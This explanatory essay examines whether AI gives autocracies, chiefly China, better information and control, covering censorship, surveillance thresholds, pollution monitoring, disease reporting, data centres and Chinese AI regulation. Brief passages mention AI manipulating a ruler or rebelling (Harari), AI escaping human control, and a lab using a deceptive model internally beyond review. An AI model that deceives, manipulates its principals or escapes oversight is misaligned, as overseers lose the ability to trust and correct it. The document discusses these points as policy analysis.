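Ceaușescu's Romania allowed only officially approved candidates, and China holds no national elections that the Party could lose, but China has other ways to learn about discontent. Officials run opinion polls that only officials may read, and they accept petitions from citizens. Karpa and colleagues argue that the state lets the internet inform the central government while preventing people from using it to organise. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2013 study suggesting that censors were slow to remove complaints because the leadership found them useful. They add that Beijing now puts more weight on social harmony and on protecting senior officials, which makes this tolerance harder to maintain.

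The economist David Yang (*China*, 2024), who also worked on the studies of police contracts, thinks that China largely escaped the lack of information that older dictatorships faced. It gave people an economic stake in the regime's survival and used an advanced bureaucracy and technology to manage information. As growth slows, he thinks, China may go back to relying on coercion. If he is right, the severity of the information problem depends on state capacity and the leadership's choices as well as on regime type, so evidence from China's more open years is a poor guide to conditions in Turkmenistan.

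### How machine learning can repeat a regime's assumptions

In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, which had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, into their decisive advantage. Machine learning finds patterns in large amounts of data, and a state that watches everybody has the most data. Farrell and colleagues reply that this mistakes a political problem for a technical one. If officials and citizens have reasons to distort the data, software trained on it will learn the distortion.

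The software's output can then make the distortion worse. Suppose two districts each contain 100 critics of the government, and the police have arrested 12 in one and 8 in the other. Software that ranks districts by past arrests sends every patrol to the first, where officers find 10 more. The records now show 22 arrests against 8, so the first district looks nearly three times as disloyal as the second, and the added data has left the police with a less accurate picture than before.

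American software has done much the same. *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (Doctorow, 2023) describes a test of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. The researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran it on drug arrests in Oakland, California, and it directed police to a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city. When they fed the resulting arrests back into the program, it recommended the same neighbourhood more strongly. So democracies can make this kind of error too. But Lum and Isaac could compare police records with an independent survey and publish what they found, and few researchers in China could do the same with police data on dissidents.

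Farrell and two colleagues argue that this lack of outside correction will lead autocracies to double down on bad decisions. They offer examples and a mechanism but don't measure the effect. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell concedes that their claims were plausible rather than proven, and points to a political scientist who had tested a similar argument.

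### Eddie Yang's censorship experiment

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang asks how well AI can censor people who already censor themselves. He started with 10 million posts from the beginning of the covid pandemic on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The authorities had not yet required platforms to censor certain posts about the pandemic, so people were still discussing it fairly freely. Yang also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score how politically sensitive a post was. He applied it to the early posts to identify the ones that censors would later have wanted to remove.

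He then modeled repression by varying how many simulated users kept their sensitive opinions to themselves or expressed opinions they did not hold. As repression increased, censorship AI trained on the resulting data became worse at telling forbidden speech from harmless speech, because it had fewer examples of forbidden speech.

The AI's accuracy fell further in a simulated crisis, in which people stopped hiding their views, because it had learned from quiet times, when hardly anyone wrote such things. Doctorow adds that its summaries of public opinion were also worst during the crisis. Censorship software is therefore least reliable in the weeks when a ruler most needs it, which is also when Ceaușescu's information failed him.

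Yang found that giving the AI many more posts from the censored platform made almost no difference. Adding posts that Chinese-language users had written on Twitter, which China's censors don't control, improved the AI significantly, though Doctorow reports that it remained much worse than AI trained on uncensored posts. An autocracy's censors may therefore depend on free speech in other countries.

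The experiment uses real posts and a real censor's model, but the repression is simulated. It can show whether accuracy rises or falls as people hide more, but not how inaccurate China's censors are in practice. Weibo was also already restricted in early 2020, and the test treats the company's model as correct even when it is wrong. The posts are Chinese, but the mechanism requires only that citizens be afraid, so it should apply to any autocracy that censors with AI, and most strongly to the most repressive.

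### Why more data does not help

Large datasets reduce random error but do not correct a consistent distortion. Suppose 40 per cent of people are unhappy with the government, and half of those claim to be happy. A sample of 1,000 statements will show about 20 per cent unhappy, give or take 2.5 points. A sample of a million will also show about 20 per cent, give or take less than a tenth of a point, so the ruler will be more certain of the wrong number.

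A ruler who knew that exactly half of the unhappy people were lying could correct the figure:

true share = observed share ÷ (1 − share who hide it) = 20% ÷ 0.5 = 40%

If he thought only a quarter were hiding it, he would get about 27 per cent. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a statistics paper on classifying censored text, proves that in a version of this problem the distortion can be corrected if its rates are known.

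In China they are hard to know. The same paper notes that platforms comply only partly with censorship orders because they want to keep their users, and that officials issue new directives every day on which topics and words to censor. Propaganda also distorts the record by adding to it. Weibo reported 50,000 government-affiliated accounts in 2012, while a later academic estimate put the number at 600,000. Fear also changes with events, so a correction that worked last year may fail in a crisis.

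Foreign data helps because it comes from people with less reason to hide their views, but they are not the people the regime censors. Nathan Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist with a stake in the matter, points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that political slang on Weibo and WeChat, China's main messaging app, may not resemble what Chinese speakers write on Western platforms. Foreign workers hired to label posts often cannot understand this slang. Law advises Chinese people abroad to write plainly so that censors cannot learn new code words from them.

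### Do language models escape the problem?

Yang published his first results in 2023, and Chinese censorship has since moved on to large language models. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that the Party uses these models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report is based on tests of models, procurement documents and job advertisements. A language model trained on text from all over the world has learned from some of the foreign data that helped in Yang's experiment. It can also use context to guess the meaning of a new euphemism, which a list of banned words cannot do. So the loss of accuracy is probably smaller than with older software, though no published test seems to have measured this.

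Eddie Yang argued in 2024 that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would still not be enough. Chinese-language training text is a product of censorship. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The two sets of embeddings linked concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives, and the difference carried over into applications built on them.

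China also orders companies to censor their chatbots, and this can damage answers that have nothing to do with dissent. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the Stanford scholar Jennifer Pan says DeepSeek was helping her plan a visit to the Great Wall when it reached the subject of Mao Zedong and deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket times. Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, says in the same interview that a government may undermine its own censorship if it relies on AI that handles politics badly. But the security services do not have to use the public version, and they could remove the restrictions from an open-weight model.

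Democracies do not escape the distortion entirely. A 2026 study in *Nature* found that Chinese state media had entered language models' training data and affected their answers. Fortune (2026) stresses that this does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) also describes the reverse effect, in which text from democracies improves the AI that autocracies use for repression. An American user asking in English about American politics should notice little of the distortion, though someone asking in Chinese about Chinese politics may notice a good deal.

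AI has not replaced human censors. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes how censors quickly suppressed discussion of it, and how a joke about immortality that one man sent on WeChat never reached his colleague. Once officials know which words to ban, software can act on them almost at once. The software flags ambiguous messages, and people decide what to do with them.

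### False alarms or misses

Even with honest data, someone has to set a decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a person or message. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may turn against the regime. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

Because protest organisers are rare, most of the people a detection system flags will not be organisers, at almost any threshold. Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 100 organisers. With a low threshold, the system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. With a high threshold, it catches 50 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 people.

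| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers caught | 90 | 50 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 4.8% |

At the low threshold, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of innocent people and 90 per cent of organisers. At the high threshold, the share of correct flags is about five times higher, but the system misses half the organisers. For half of its flags to be correct while it still caught 50 organisers, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 20,000.

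Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of data or engineering will remove the dilemma. A regime would always have to choose a threshold, but the choice would matter less as prediction improved. If a system caught 95 organisers and wrongly flagged only ten people, the police would have little reason to worry about the errors. The researchers' argument therefore depends on political prediction staying far less accurate than that. They expect it to, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt by wearing masks or moving to private chats, and officials manipulate the figures by which their superiors judge them. Eddie Yang also finds that the data is worst where repression is heaviest.

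Any state that uses prediction faces this choice. The Dutch tax authority used software to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, for money they did not owe. Journalists, members of parliament and lawyers took years to expose this, but the government resigned over it in January 2021. A democracy can make the same mistake and be slow to correct it, but it has the advantage that victims can take their complaints to people like these.

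Anastasopoulos and Lian expect autocracies to experience what they call threshold whiplash. Beijing judges local officials by whether they keep order, so these officials tighten controls, especially around politically sensitive dates. Nobody below the national leadership has much reason to loosen them. When the backlash becomes serious, Beijing abruptly relaxes the rules and repairs the damage with propaganda.

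### The end of zero-covid

Their main example is China's reversal on covid in 2022. For nearly three years local officials had enforced lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine to keep infections close to zero. In November protests broke out across the country, and many people held up blank sheets of paper. People understood the message, but the sheets had no forbidden text for censors to find. On 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of these measures.

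The case fits the theory in one respect, because quarantine rules set a threshold for how remote a link to an infected person still makes someone a risk, and China kept that threshold very low for years. But Beijing was already loosening its rules on 11 November, two weeks before the largest demonstrations, when it told officials to stop tracing the contacts of close contacts. The Omicron variant was spreading too fast for lockdowns to contain, and the cost of testing was draining local budgets. The protests did not start the change, but they probably made it faster and more drastic.

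AI was not central to the episode either, since people decided whom to quarantine by following rules, with help from phone apps. The episode is better evidence of how authoritarian governments correct a policy than of how well prediction software works. The leadership kept to one extreme for too long, then moved to the other within weeks, in winter, with many old people not fully vaccinated. Outside estimates put the deaths that followed at more than a million. Many democracies also loosened restrictions late or clumsily, but most did it in stages, under open criticism from both sides.

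### Repression that works without accuracy

Surveillance can keep people quiet even if most of its alarms are false. Someone thinking of organising a protest doesn't care what share of flags are correct. They care how much more likely the police are to come for them if they organise than if they stay at home:

added risk from organising = (share of organisers caught − share of innocent people flagged) × punishment

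In the example, the low threshold deters with 90 − 1 = 89 per cent of the punishment, and the high threshold with about 50 per cent. The low threshold is therefore a much better deterrent, even though 99 in 100 of its flags are wrong. It stops working only if false alarms become so common that staying at home no longer keeps people safe. If the police flagged 60 per cent of innocent people, the added risk of punishment would fall to 30 per cent, and a large part of the city would have a grievance.

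An autocracy may also be able to tolerate the false alarms. If checking each person took an officer one hour, a single round of 10,089 flags would occupy about six officers for a year. A new round every week would need nearly 300, which would be a heavy burden but possible for a police state. Across China's 1.4 billion people, a single round would flag about 14 million. In a democracy, many of those people could sue, complain to a newspaper or vote against the government, so wrong flags cause an autocracy fewer problems. That gives autocracies an advantage in using inaccurate AI early for repression, but it does not make the AI any better.

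Some censorship may work better because it is indiscriminate. Research on 28 million censored articles, summarised by Poliscidata, found that most had nothing to do with politically threatening topics. People who learned that censors removed both political and non-political material expressed more support for censorship and the regime than people who learned only about the political removals. The researchers think that broad censorship makes censorship seem normal. Survey respondents in an autocracy may falsify their preferences, but both groups had reason to be careful, so fear alone does not easily explain the gap.

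Fear also depends on what people believe the system can do, so a government that exaggerates its AI gets some of the benefit of better AI without building it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They recommend that democratic activists explain how the systems work and where they fail. This could backfire if the systems turned out to be better than activists thought. In a crisis, the bluff may collapse without activists exposing it, once people see that thousands of protesters have gone unpunished.

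*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes how China combines software with a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres, community police stations and informers that reaches into everyday life. A commenter on Farrell's essay objected that the Party has ruled since 1949 without reliable data on what people think. The commenter attributed its survival to a cohesive elite, close ties with the army and a weak civil society, explanations that come from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. If these explanations are right, AI that misreads public opinion may lead to bad policy without endangering the regime.

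But the human network is expensive. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. AI could save money and reduce the regime's dependence on people who might lie or refuse orders, as Roberts notes. Pan is less sure about the savings, because AI also makes text cheaper to produce, which gives censors more to read.

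### More repression, and more ways to resist it

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has described leaders who have to weigh the benefits of digital repression against public anger and harm to their reputation (in a book excerpt published by the Council on Foreign Relations). In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Shreya Joshi (2026) argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. Security agents can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage far faster than they could by hand. In 2021 mainly a few repressive states, led by China, used AI in this way. As the cost of running advanced models falls, governments with much less capacity can afford it too.

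Their index of digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from an average of 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91, but that count is not very informative because the average itself moved. The higher average is a real increase on the index, but it does not isolate the effect of AI, since a government can shut down the internet without it. Scores also rose in some countries that had ranked low, including the United States, Argentina and Italy. The trend therefore partly reflects how governments of any kind use cheap surveillance, and partly that more of them are becoming less democratic.

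Feldstein and Joshi, by contrast, argue that the same technologies make it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. They cite Hungary, where exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped defeat a powerful incumbent, and Bangladesh and Nepal, where young protesters with smartphones forced leaders from office. Social media played a larger role than AI in these cases, and Nepal was a democracy.

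Hungary, which V-Dem classed as an electoral autocracy, is closest to the situation Gehlbach and colleagues describe. Its government had tilted elections in its own favour but could still lose them, and voters used one to tell it what they thought. A closed autocracy such as China avoids the risk of losing an election but has to find out what people think in other ways.

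## Can automated monitoring give rulers honest information?

A ruler who cannot trust what people say can try to measure things directly. Sensors have no career incentive to misreport, so a state with enough of them, and AI to interpret their data, might see what officials and citizens hid from earlier dictators. This is the best reply to the claim that AI inherits the dictator's information problem, and good evidence from China supports part of this argument.

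### Harari's argument and his doubts

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), Yuval Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody at the centre could process so much information quickly enough, which he thinks is one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. He expects AI to remove this disadvantage. He argues that if a government made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records, its medical research would far outdo that of countries that keep such data private.

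His medical example avoids Farrell and colleagues' objection about distorted data, because a DNA sequencer reads the sample itself and a frightened patient cannot change the result. His argument is therefore strongest where machines take the measurements.

Harari has since raised his own doubts about whether AI favours dictatorship. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels, he calls the idea a prominent hypothesis that not everyone accepts. He adds that AI makes mistakes, and that a dictatorship lacks the courts, free media and fair elections that could correct them.

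He also now doubts that AI will stay obedient. In 2018 he wrote that AI "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", but by 2024 he was warning dictators against AI, because powerful subordinates overthrew dozens of Roman emperors and no democratic revolution ever toppled one. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he adds that an AI system that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it would have to manipulate only one person. But this danger comes from letting AI make decisions, so a ruler who only wants accurate pollution figures faces much less of it.

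### How much autocracies exaggerate their growth

In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that the output figures in the province he ran were "man-made". He said he looked instead at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, which were harder to invent.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, did something similar for 184 countries, using satellite records of light at night from 1992 to 2013. Places generally get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot alter the satellite records. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported higher economic growth than democracies, and Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a government reports a true rate of 2 per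 cent as 2.7. Over 20 years, the true rate would make an economy 49 per cent larger, while the reported rate would make it look 70 per cent larger.

Autocracies might instead produce more per unit of light, perhaps because their industries differ. Martinez controlled for many differences between countries. He also found a larger gap where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, which differences in industry would not easily explain. Estimates of manipulation are lower when the link between light and output can vary from country to country, so 35 per cent may be too high.

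This evidence covers autocracies in general, but it concerns what governments tell the world, which may differ from what their rulers believe. A dictator can order the exaggeration and keep accurate figures for himself. Air pollution in China is a better test of whether automated monitoring can help a ruler, because the central government wanted the truth and local officials were hiding it.

### What happened when China automated its pollution monitors

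Chinese city leaders' careers depended partly on reducing air pollution, and their own environmental bureaus reported the readings. Nobody in the central government checked them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing posted its own hourly readings on Twitter. They were typically higher than the official ones, and the public began to doubt the government's figures. The central government responded with a national network that sent it each station's readings in real time and published them online. The system raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations diverged.

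Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, used the change to measure how much the cities had been hiding. They found the exact day on which each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, joined the network, and compared readings just before and just after it, a method called regression discontinuity. Weather and traffic change the air gradually or at random, so they would not make pollution jump in many cities on the day each one joined. The equipment that measured PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so new instruments could not explain a jump either.

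Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average reading after automation. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, and neither did readings at American diplomatic posts in five Chinese cities. In the version published in 2022, the average rise was 28.2 micrograms, or about 30 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring*. Over the year after the increase, reported levels stayed 24 to 32 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been.

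Officials had mainly hidden PM10 pollution, the figure that mattered to their careers. PM10 determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, while nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide rarely did. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change reliably. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could study individually, 33 had clearly been underreporting, and poorer and more polluted cities underreported more.

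Ordinary people also responded to the new system. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent, though the accompanying publicity probably caused some of the increase.

So automation can give an autocracy better information without a free press or elections. The evidence comes from China, but any state able to build and run such a network could do the same, with the largest gains where officials had lied most. The embassy's readings also contributed by helping to expose the problem. The regime could not control them, just as it could not control the Twitter posts that improved the censorship software in Eddie Yang's experiment.

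### How cities got round the monitors

Automation made it harder to change pollution readings, but city bureaus still maintained the monitoring stations. Some bureaus sprayed water near the sensors to clean the air. In Xi'an, officials put cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose.

In 2016 the central government handed the maintenance of nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, and gave each one cities in several provinces so that none would grow close to local officials. But the firms also sold monitoring equipment and services to local governments. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began giving more of this business to the firm that ran their monitors. Among cities and firms that did business at some point, that firm's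 chance of a contract in any given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, against a usual rate of 12.5 per cent before the reform. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to win promotion.

After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite estimates of pollution did not fall. The city also penalised fewer polluting factories within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues calculate that the deals undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in these cities. A figure above 100 would mean that a city ended up worse off than without the reform.

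They infer tampering from the gap between the stations and the satellites, and did not observe it directly. The satellite estimates are much less precise, and the cities that signed these contracts were more polluted to begin with. But the timing of the fall and the role of promotion both suggest that officials were trying to improve their figures. The problem was also far from universal, since only 39 per cent of the cities that bought anything from the six firms ever had a contract with the one that ran their monitors.

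Monitors in democracies also side with the people they monitor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, when India still counted as a democracy, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported falsely low readings. In an experiment there, a central fund paid the auditors, officials assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their work. The reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. An autocracy could make the same changes.

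Autocracies find it harder to accept checks they do not run. Two of the three researchers who exposed the Chinese deals work in Shanghai, so Beijing evidently tolerates some outside scrutiny of local officials. But the researchers relied on a public database of government contracts that used to go back to 2015. In 2024 the government limited access to the most recent three years, which would make a study like theirs much harder to repeat.

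### Why the disease alarm failed in Wuhan

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, Chinese officials were slow to report cases. The government then spent 700 million yuan on a network that connected all its disease control centres and 98 per cent of medical institutions above county level, according to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*. Hospitals could report to Beijing within hours without going through local leaders. The network helped in a 2013 bird flu outbreak, and in July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill.

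In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The national reporting system had a category for such cases, but hospitals usually asked local health officials before reporting anything troublesome. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald carried in March 2020, found that those officials kept the cases out of the system. By 30 December, disease control offices in the city had counted 25 cases. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* (Dali Yang, 2026) reports that George Gao, the head of China's national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak that day from social media. Some of the first cases entered the system on 3 January.

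By then officials were also controlling which patients were counted. From 3 January Wuhan's health commission recognised only patients who had been to a particular seafood market or had been in close contact with someone who had. Suppose 100 people had the disease and 30 had a link to the market. The system would show only those 30. The outbreak would look smaller than it was, and the records would seem to confirm that the market was the source even if the virus was spreading from person to person across the city. Software with only those 30 records could not detect the error.

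Some information existed but did not reach people who would have understood it. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a report of 30 December in which provincial and city investigators found no clusters of cases, although several members of one family had the disease. Specialists at the national centre would probably have recognised the family's cases as a sign that the virus could spread between people, but they did not see the report. Dali Yang says the authorities had several genetic sequences of the virus around the new year. He thinks officials and experts interpreted the evidence too narrowly, while the authorities investigated or punished doctors who circulated warnings.

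For most of the first half of January, Wuhan reported no new cases. It reported four on 18 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after that. The city went into lockdown on 23 January. According to one study cited by the New York Times, acting a week earlier could have cut infections by two thirds.

A pollution monitor measures a known substance every hour whether or not anyone wants it to, and its readings can be checked against satellite data. The disease network was automatic only after someone had typed in a case. No instrument in Wuhan's hospitals could recognise a disease that nobody had yet identified, so a doctor had to notice it, an official had to allow the report, and someone in Beijing had to see it and act.

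Some of what went wrong also happened in a democracy. In early 2020 the United States mostly limited testing to people who had recently been to China or had met a known patient, which hid local spread just as Wuhan's rule did. Helen Chu, a researcher in Seattle, tested samples without approval in late February and found a local case. Officials told her team to stop, but within two weeks she was able to describe all this to the New York Times. Narrow definitions are a risk in any large bureaucracy, but autocracies are more likely to punish people who challenge them, which makes the mistake last longer. Jane Duckett of the University of Glasgow and her co-authors attribute the Chinese failure to ordinary politics, arguing that after SARS China centralised early disease reporting but left everyday incentives and relations of authority unchanged.

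China has since tried to make its system harder to block. Under rules issued in December 2025, the authorities also monitor visits to fever clinics, online sales of medicine and public discussion. A hospital director who hides cases can't easily hide a rush on fever medicine. New laws protect people who report outbreaks, and since February 2026 the first to report a major one can earn a reward. Dali Yang thinks China will probably handle the next outbreak better, but expects the first uncertain days to remain the hardest. Someone still has to decide that a rise in medicine sales matters, and the national disease control agency must uphold the Party's leadership.

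### Idle data centres

Beijing also needs accurate information about its own AI programme. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing plan encouraged companies and local governments to build data centres in the west, where electricity is cheap, to serve the crowded east. Local leaders hoped to attract investment and raise their standing, so they offered subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that more than 500 projects were announced across the country in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. It cites Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle.

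In May 2026 The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* put use at some western centres as low as 20 to 30 per cent, against an official goal of more than 60. Neither figure is a national average. But they show why the number of data centres is a poor measure of progress:

useful compute = capacity × share in use

A province that uses 25 per cent of its 10 units of capacity gets 2.5 units of work. A province that uses 70 per cent of its 4 units gets 2.8, but a list of what each has built would make it look less than half as successful.

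China can have idle data centres while its best laboratories are short of compute because the idle capacity is often in the wrong place or of the wrong kind. The Strategist describes data centres in western China with too little fibre-optic cable to answer eastern users quickly, too few skilled workers, and chips that follow incompatible standards. A laboratory training a large model needs thousands of good chips that work together, and cannot easily assemble them from half-empty data centres in several provinces.

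The leadership did find out, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Beijing has since told cities not to build large new data centres if existing ones are less than half used, and it now requires 60 per cent use everywhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, officials also plan to link the centres so that they can sell spare capacity. Software can automatically report how busy a chip is, but an operator who had to reach 60 per cent could run pointless calculations, much as officials in Xi'an lowered pollution readings by stuffing cotton into air monitors.

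Private investors in democracies overbuild too. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid so much fibre-optic cable that most of it went unused for years, but several went bankrupt, which quickly stopped the building. Local governments in China can keep building for longer. Guizhou, one of the plan's showcase provinces, had still not made a profit on its data centres by 2026. More than a year after Xi's question, Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) described local governments still using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres, hoping AI would replace lost property income. They already knew that Beijing disapproved of duplication, but they needed investment and revenue.

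### DeepSeek in government offices

Local governments rushed to adopt AI software in the same way. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, many had announced that they were installing it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 AI "employees" that February to handle tasks such as checking documents and directing residents' complaints to the right office. The district reported that checking documents took 90 per cent less time. The saving may be real, but Futian was measuring its own project and would have been embarrassed to report that the software hardly helped.

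Beijing was already trying to stop officials from adopting technology for show. In December 2023 the Party's internet authorities issued rules against "formalism at the fingertips", meaning apps that made junior officials log in daily, upload photographs and compete for points to prove that they were working. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning agency published guidelines for large AI models in government. The two agencies told counties and lower levels of government to use computing power and models from higher levels instead of building their own, and to treat AI as an assistant to officials.

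Sharing models should reduce waste, but it does little to make reports to Beijing more honest. If a village official exaggerates the number of families who have escaped poverty, a language model will turn the false number into a better-written report. Another model in the provincial capital may then combine that report with hundreds of others. AI could catch the lie if it also had data the official did not control, such as electricity use or bank records, and if someone above him wanted to know.

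## Can authoritarian governments regulate and stop AI faster?

China had binding rules for chatbots less than nine months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Union (EU) took more than two and a half years to impose its first duties on the companies that make the models behind such chatbots. But the EU passed a broad law through its parliament and its member governments, while Chinese regulators issued a narrow rule on their own authority. Some regulators in democracies are just as fast when they act on their own authority.

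### From problem to rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has led five main sets of AI rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the first four, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* adds the fifth.

| Rules on | Draft published | In force | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
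| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar media) | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| AI companions | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

The average of eight months is quick, but regulation looks slower when counted from the first sign of trouble. Chinese platforms were already using recommendation algorithms widely in the late 2010s. Zao, an app that put users' faces into film scenes, set off a panic about deepfakes in China in 2019, more than three years before the deep synthesis rules took effect.

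Rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, allow a direct comparison between China and the United States. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, a case that Chinese policy experts often cite. New York's law on companions took effect about 12 months after the lawsuit, California's after about 14 months and China's rules after about 21 months. *China Is Worried About AI Companions* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) found that the Californian law and the Chinese draft had much in common. Both require chatbots to remind people to take a break, after three hours in California and two in China. Californians can sue a company that breaks the law, while in China enforcement is mainly up to the regulator.

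China moves quickly once it has a draft, but it doesn't reliably start sooner. It also listens to objections, at least from companies and experts. The April 2023 draft on generative AI required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars published criticisms, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version was much milder. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the regulator also softened several requirements in its rules on AI companions, but banned virtual partners for minors.

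### The case for small, fast rules

The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, defends this method in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an article for the state-owned China Daily. She describes a "small, fast and targeted" approach, in which regulators wait until an application causes concrete problems, write a rule for that application, and use what they learn to write the next one. The rules on generative AI apply mainly to services, which leaves developers room to improve the underlying models. Because the rules are labeled "interim," companies can expect revisions.

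Good evidence supports part of her argument. Regulators created a filing system for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and could adapt it to chatbots a year later. When they issued the labelling rules, they also had the technical standard explaining how to apply the labels ready. A legislature that tries to foresee every use of AI can easily write rules that are out of date before they apply, as the EU nearly did when ChatGPT appeared during its negotiations.

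The approach suits visible harms that build up gradually, such as fraud with cloned voices, much better than dangers that might be severe the first time they occur. Gardels worries about AI escaping human control, which has so far appeared only in limited incidents. A regulator who strictly followed Zhang's method would therefore have little to regulate on this danger until something serious happened.

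### How filing and review work

Under the filing system, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm and assess its own risks. For public chatbots, filing has become close to licensing. The company tests its model, a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration checks the results and asks its own questions, and the national office decides whether the service may open. Singer and Sheehan count 238 generative AI services that completed the process in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

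The tests come from TC260, a national standards committee that works closely with the regulator. The first version of its standard, published in February 2024, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The company tests its model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

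Such a test can find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 test questions triggers it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Even if one did, the model would still pass, because a single bad answer in 1,000 is far below the limit.

The rules also exclude research and models that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a deceptive model and use it internally without this review. Ethics rules in force since March 2026 partly fill the gap by requiring organisations to set up ethics committees. They may also require outside experts to review highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

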